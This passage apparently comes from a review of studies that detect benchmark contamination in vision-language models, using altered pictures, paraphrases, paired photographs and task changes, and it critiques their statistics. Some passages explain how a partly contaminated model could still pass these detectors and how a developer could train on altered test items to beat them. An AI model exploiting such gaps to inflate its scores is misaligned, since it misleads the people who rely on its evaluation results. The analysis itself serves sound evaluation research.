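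Park and colleagues tried several other detectors on their contaminated models. One replaces the wrong options with irrelevant ones, which makes a question easier for anyone who understands it. A contaminated model is supposed to lose accuracy anyway, but all six contaminated LLaVA models in the main MMStar comparison gained accuracy. Another detector checks whether a model can complete the text of a test question. Contaminated models should match the text more often, but the match rate on MMStar fell from 13.8% for clean Qwen2-VL to 1.0% after three epochs of retraining. A model can therefore answer nearly all of a test's questions correctly without being able to reproduce their text.

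### Whether rewording defeats memory

In a further experiment, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each test question and kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. They trained the models only on these paraphrases and then tested them on the original wording. Qwen2-VL scored 98.0% on MMStar after three epochs, compared with 97.2% when it had trained on the originals. What it had memorised carried over to the original wording almost perfectly, presumably because it could recognise each item from the picture and the answer options.

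A model trained on one wording of the questions scored 98% on another wording, but 54.3% when the picture and the answer changed. Rewording alone may therefore hardly lower scores on a leaked benchmark.

A text-only study found the opposite. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Models that had seen enough copies solved most of the original problems, but every model scored between 0% and 0.04% on paraphrases that kept the same numbers.

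The two results may differ because of how much the models had to recall. Qwen2-VL only had to choose one of four options, while the models in the MATH study had to reproduce whole solutions, sometimes hundreds of words long. Those models were also too small to solve a problem any other way when its new wording no longer triggered the memorised solution.

Song and colleagues found an intermediate result with captions. They translated each caption into Chinese and back, removed key words from both the original and the back-translated version, and asked the model to fill them in. Training on 1,000 captions from the benchmark NoCaps raised scores by an average of 5.2 points on the original captions but by only 1.1 on the back-translated ones. The model had to produce the exact missing word, so a change in wording removed most of the benefit.

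### Rotating and recolouring the picture

Lu, Miao and Lam (2024) had earlier tested simple image changes in the same way in *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models*. They collected 1,000 new screenshots from video games, had GPT-4o write 2,561 questions and answers about them, and had people check these. They set aside a tenth of the data as the test and trained one model on the rest. They trained a second model on a set of the same size, but with some of the items replaced by test items. Comparing these two models is better than comparing the second with a model that had no extra training, because both learned about the same games and the same style of question.

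The table shows how closely the answers of InternVL2-2B matched the reference answers, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Image change | Clean model | Contaminated model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 78.7 | 16.2 |
| Red and blue swapped | 57.5 | 70.8 | 13.3 |
| Mirrored | 51.7 | 59.8 | 8.1 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 58.3 | 65.1 | 6.8 |
| Rotated by 180 degrees | 44.6 | 50.9 | 6.3 |
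| Rotated by 120 degrees | 44.4 | 47.9 | 3.5 |

Rotating the images worked better than swapping their colours in Lu and colleagues' tests, although they recommend the colour swap. The colour swap removed about a fifth of the contaminated model's advantage, while a 30-degree rotation removed more than half and lowered the clean model's score slightly less. On all three of the study's measures, the rotation also brought the contaminated model's score closer to the clean model's original score than the colour swap did.

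The researchers argue, in part, that developers couldn't easily train a model to cope with swapped colours, because mixing colour-swapped pictures into the training data didn't improve the model's scores. But a developer who wanted to beat the test would add colour-swapped copies of the test items themselves, which that experiment didn't try.

No change in the table removed the advantage completely, and the larger rotations also lowered the clean model's score by up to 20 points. The test used only about 100 pictures, so the differences between the rotations may be due to chance.

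### How the easier pictures affect the test

LLaVA's gain of 31.5 points on the new MMStar pictures is far too large for items supposed to be about as hard as the originals. One cause is the caption, which tends to emphasise whatever the question asks about. In an example from the paper, a small, barely legible traffic sign becomes large and clear. The filter probably adds to the gain, because people removed every ambiguous new picture but didn't apply the same standard to the originals.

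Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the new items than on the old ones. Easier items make false alarms less likely, but they also give a contaminated model room to hide. Suppose a clean model scores p₀ on the originals and p₁ on the new items. A contaminated version has memorised a share m of the items and always repeats those answers. It scores m + (1 − m)p₀ on the originals and (1 − m)p₁ on the new items, and the two are equal when

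m = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + p₁ − p₀)

With Qwen2-VL's scores on MMStar, m is about 14%. A version that had memorised a smaller share of the items would still score higher on the new pictures and pass. If it repeated the old answer on only some of the memorised items, as the 99% model seems to have done, it could have memorised about a quarter of the test and still passed.

The team also ran the test on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models, which it assumed had not been trained on the test questions. It took their higher scores on the new pictures as support for the method, but the scores would be much the same if the models had memorised a modest share of the questions.

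On RealWorldQA, the original and altered sets are closer in difficulty. Clean Qwen2-VL scored 70.5% on the originals and 71.4% on the new pictures, while the version with a retrained language model scored 85.2% on the originals and 46.6% on the new pictures after three epochs of training. But when the two sets are equally hard, flagging every drop risks flagging clean models. If a quarter of the answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference with 440 items is about 2.4 points, so a clean model could easily score a point lower by chance.

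Discarding so many items could also have left an unusual sample. On the original questions, clean Qwen2-VL scored about two points higher on the remaining MMStar items than on the full set, and LLaVA scored five points higher, so the remaining items seem slightly easier than average. The method also can't test questions about things that Flux draws badly, such as small print.

### Automating the filter

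Park and colleagues replaced the human check on RealWorldQA with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It kept 294 items, including 253 of the 440 that people had kept, which the team describes as high agreement. Counting the items that both rejected, o3 and the human check agreed on 70% of all 765 items, compared with 48% expected by chance. If people were right to reject the other 41 items that o3 kept, about 14% of the automated set is faulty.

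On the filtered set, every contaminated model still scored lower on the new pictures, and both clean models scored higher. However, the clean Qwen2-VL model scored only 0.7 points higher, a difference of two questions.

Captions for 1,000 items cost less than $1.50, o3's checks cost less than $2, and each picture takes 15 to 20 seconds to generate on one graphics card. When the open model Molmo-7B-D wrote the captions instead of GPT-4o, 398 items passed a human check and the results followed the same pattern.

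### Real photographs and other kinds of training

NaturalBench pairs photographs that have different answers to the same question, so testing on it requires no generated pictures. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on one photograph from each pair and tested it on the other. The clean model scored 65.6% on the first set and 65.9% on the second, so the two were about equally hard. After three epochs of training with all its weights unfrozen, the contaminated model scored 98.6% on the photographs it had seen and 52.7% on the others. This is perhaps the most convincing result in the study, because neither easier items nor editing errors can explain it.

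The method also detected contamination in a larger model and in a mixed training set. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, trained on RealWorldQA with LoRA, fell from 77.1% to 34.8% on the new pictures. The team also trained the 7B models on 11,280 questions from six benchmarks, with RealWorldQA making up less than 7% of the data. Every contaminated version still scored lower on the new pictures.

Detection was weaker when models had to write a description instead of choosing an option. The team trained LLaVA on 500 captioned images and tested it on 500 altered counterparts, with GPT-4o judging whether each description matched the correct caption. After one epoch, three of the four contaminated versions scored slightly higher on the altered images than on the originals and would have passed as clean. They also scored about 11 to 12 points higher than the clean model on the altered images, so they had learned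 much that helped with images they hadn't seen.

### Slight exposure during pretraining

Training on a benchmark three times exposes a model to the test much more heavily than a few copies on the web would. To imitate a more realistic leak, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into the 665,000 examples normally used to teach LLaVA to follow instructions, and trained for one epoch. The contaminated model's score fell from 51.8% on the original items to 50.0% on the new pictures, while the clean model's score rose from 52.1% to 56.4%.

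They count this as a successful detection, but the drop is only eight questions out of 440. The leak also hadn't raised the model's original score, so there was no inflation to detect. Song and colleagues raised LLaVA's score much more by adding ScienceQA items to its instruction data, though some of that gain probably came from practice with the subject and format.

In the MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues included between one and 3,162 copies of the test in the models' training data. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about the same as models that had not been trained on the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to their maximum. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of all its training text, a far larger share than any benchmark is likely to have in a commercial model's data. However, larger models memorise more easily, and the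 same number of copies raised their scores more.

Heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions when the team continued training them on new text. Training on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. Test questions leaked early in training may therefore matter less than the same questions added near the end.

Nearly all the models trained on a single copy of the test predicted the text of its solutions better than the team estimated was possible with any amount of clean training, although they solved no more problems. A leak can therefore be detected from a model's word probabilities even when it doesn't affect the model's score. The fine-tuning experiments are examples of heavy memorisation, so a detection method that misses it there is unlikely to catch a fainter leak.

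### Changing the task

Liu and Zhang change the task instead of the test item because they expect small changes to an item to leave a model's memory of it intact and large changes to make the question ambiguous. The MMStar paraphrases support the first expectation. NaturalBench is a counterexample to the second, since its photographs change the answer but leave the question clear.

For each picture, the model answers the benchmark question, writes a caption, proposes a question of its own, and judges whether a suggested answer is correct. A second model grades the captions and proposed questions. Liu and Zhang expect a contaminated model to score high on the leaked task and lower on the others.

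In an experiment, training Qwen2.5-VL on RealWorldQA's test questions raised its question-answering score from 58.8% to 96.2% for the 3B model and from 63.3% to 96.2% for the 7B model. Captioning scores fell slightly, from 88.5% to 85.2% for the 3B model and from 91.6% to 90.8% for the 7B model.

After training, the 7B model's score for judging suggested answers barely changed, going from 89.4% to 89.2%. Judging an answer requires the same fact as giving one, so if the model had learned to read the pictures better, its judging should have improved along with its answers. It seems to have learned the answers in a way that it could use only when asked the original questions.

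The team's summary measure, the standard deviation of the four scores, doesn't capture this. It rose from 11.1 to 11.8 points for the 3B model but fell from 13.3 to 10.3 for the 7B model. Question answering had been the larger model's weakest task, or close to it, so training on the test questions made its four scores more even. By this measure, the contaminated 7B model looks like a better generalist than the uncontaminated one.

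Models that nobody had deliberately contaminated also scored unevenly across tasks. On RealWorldQA, the gap between a model's best and worst task ranged from 17 points for OpenAI's o4-mini to 46 for the open model MM-Eureka. The contaminated 3B model's gap was 33 points. Some tasks are easier than others, and the grader may score captions more leniently than proposed questions, so a tester can't interpret the gap without knowing how an uncontaminated version of the same model would score.

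The scores may not be stable enough for small comparisons. The untrained 3B model's score for proposing questions is 70.8% in the contamination experiment but 91.7% in the paper's main table for RealWorldQA. Its score for judging answers is 80.4% in the experiment and 64.4% in the main table. After contamination, the model's score for proposing questions fell by 7.4 points, much less than the unexplained 20.9-point difference between the two tables.
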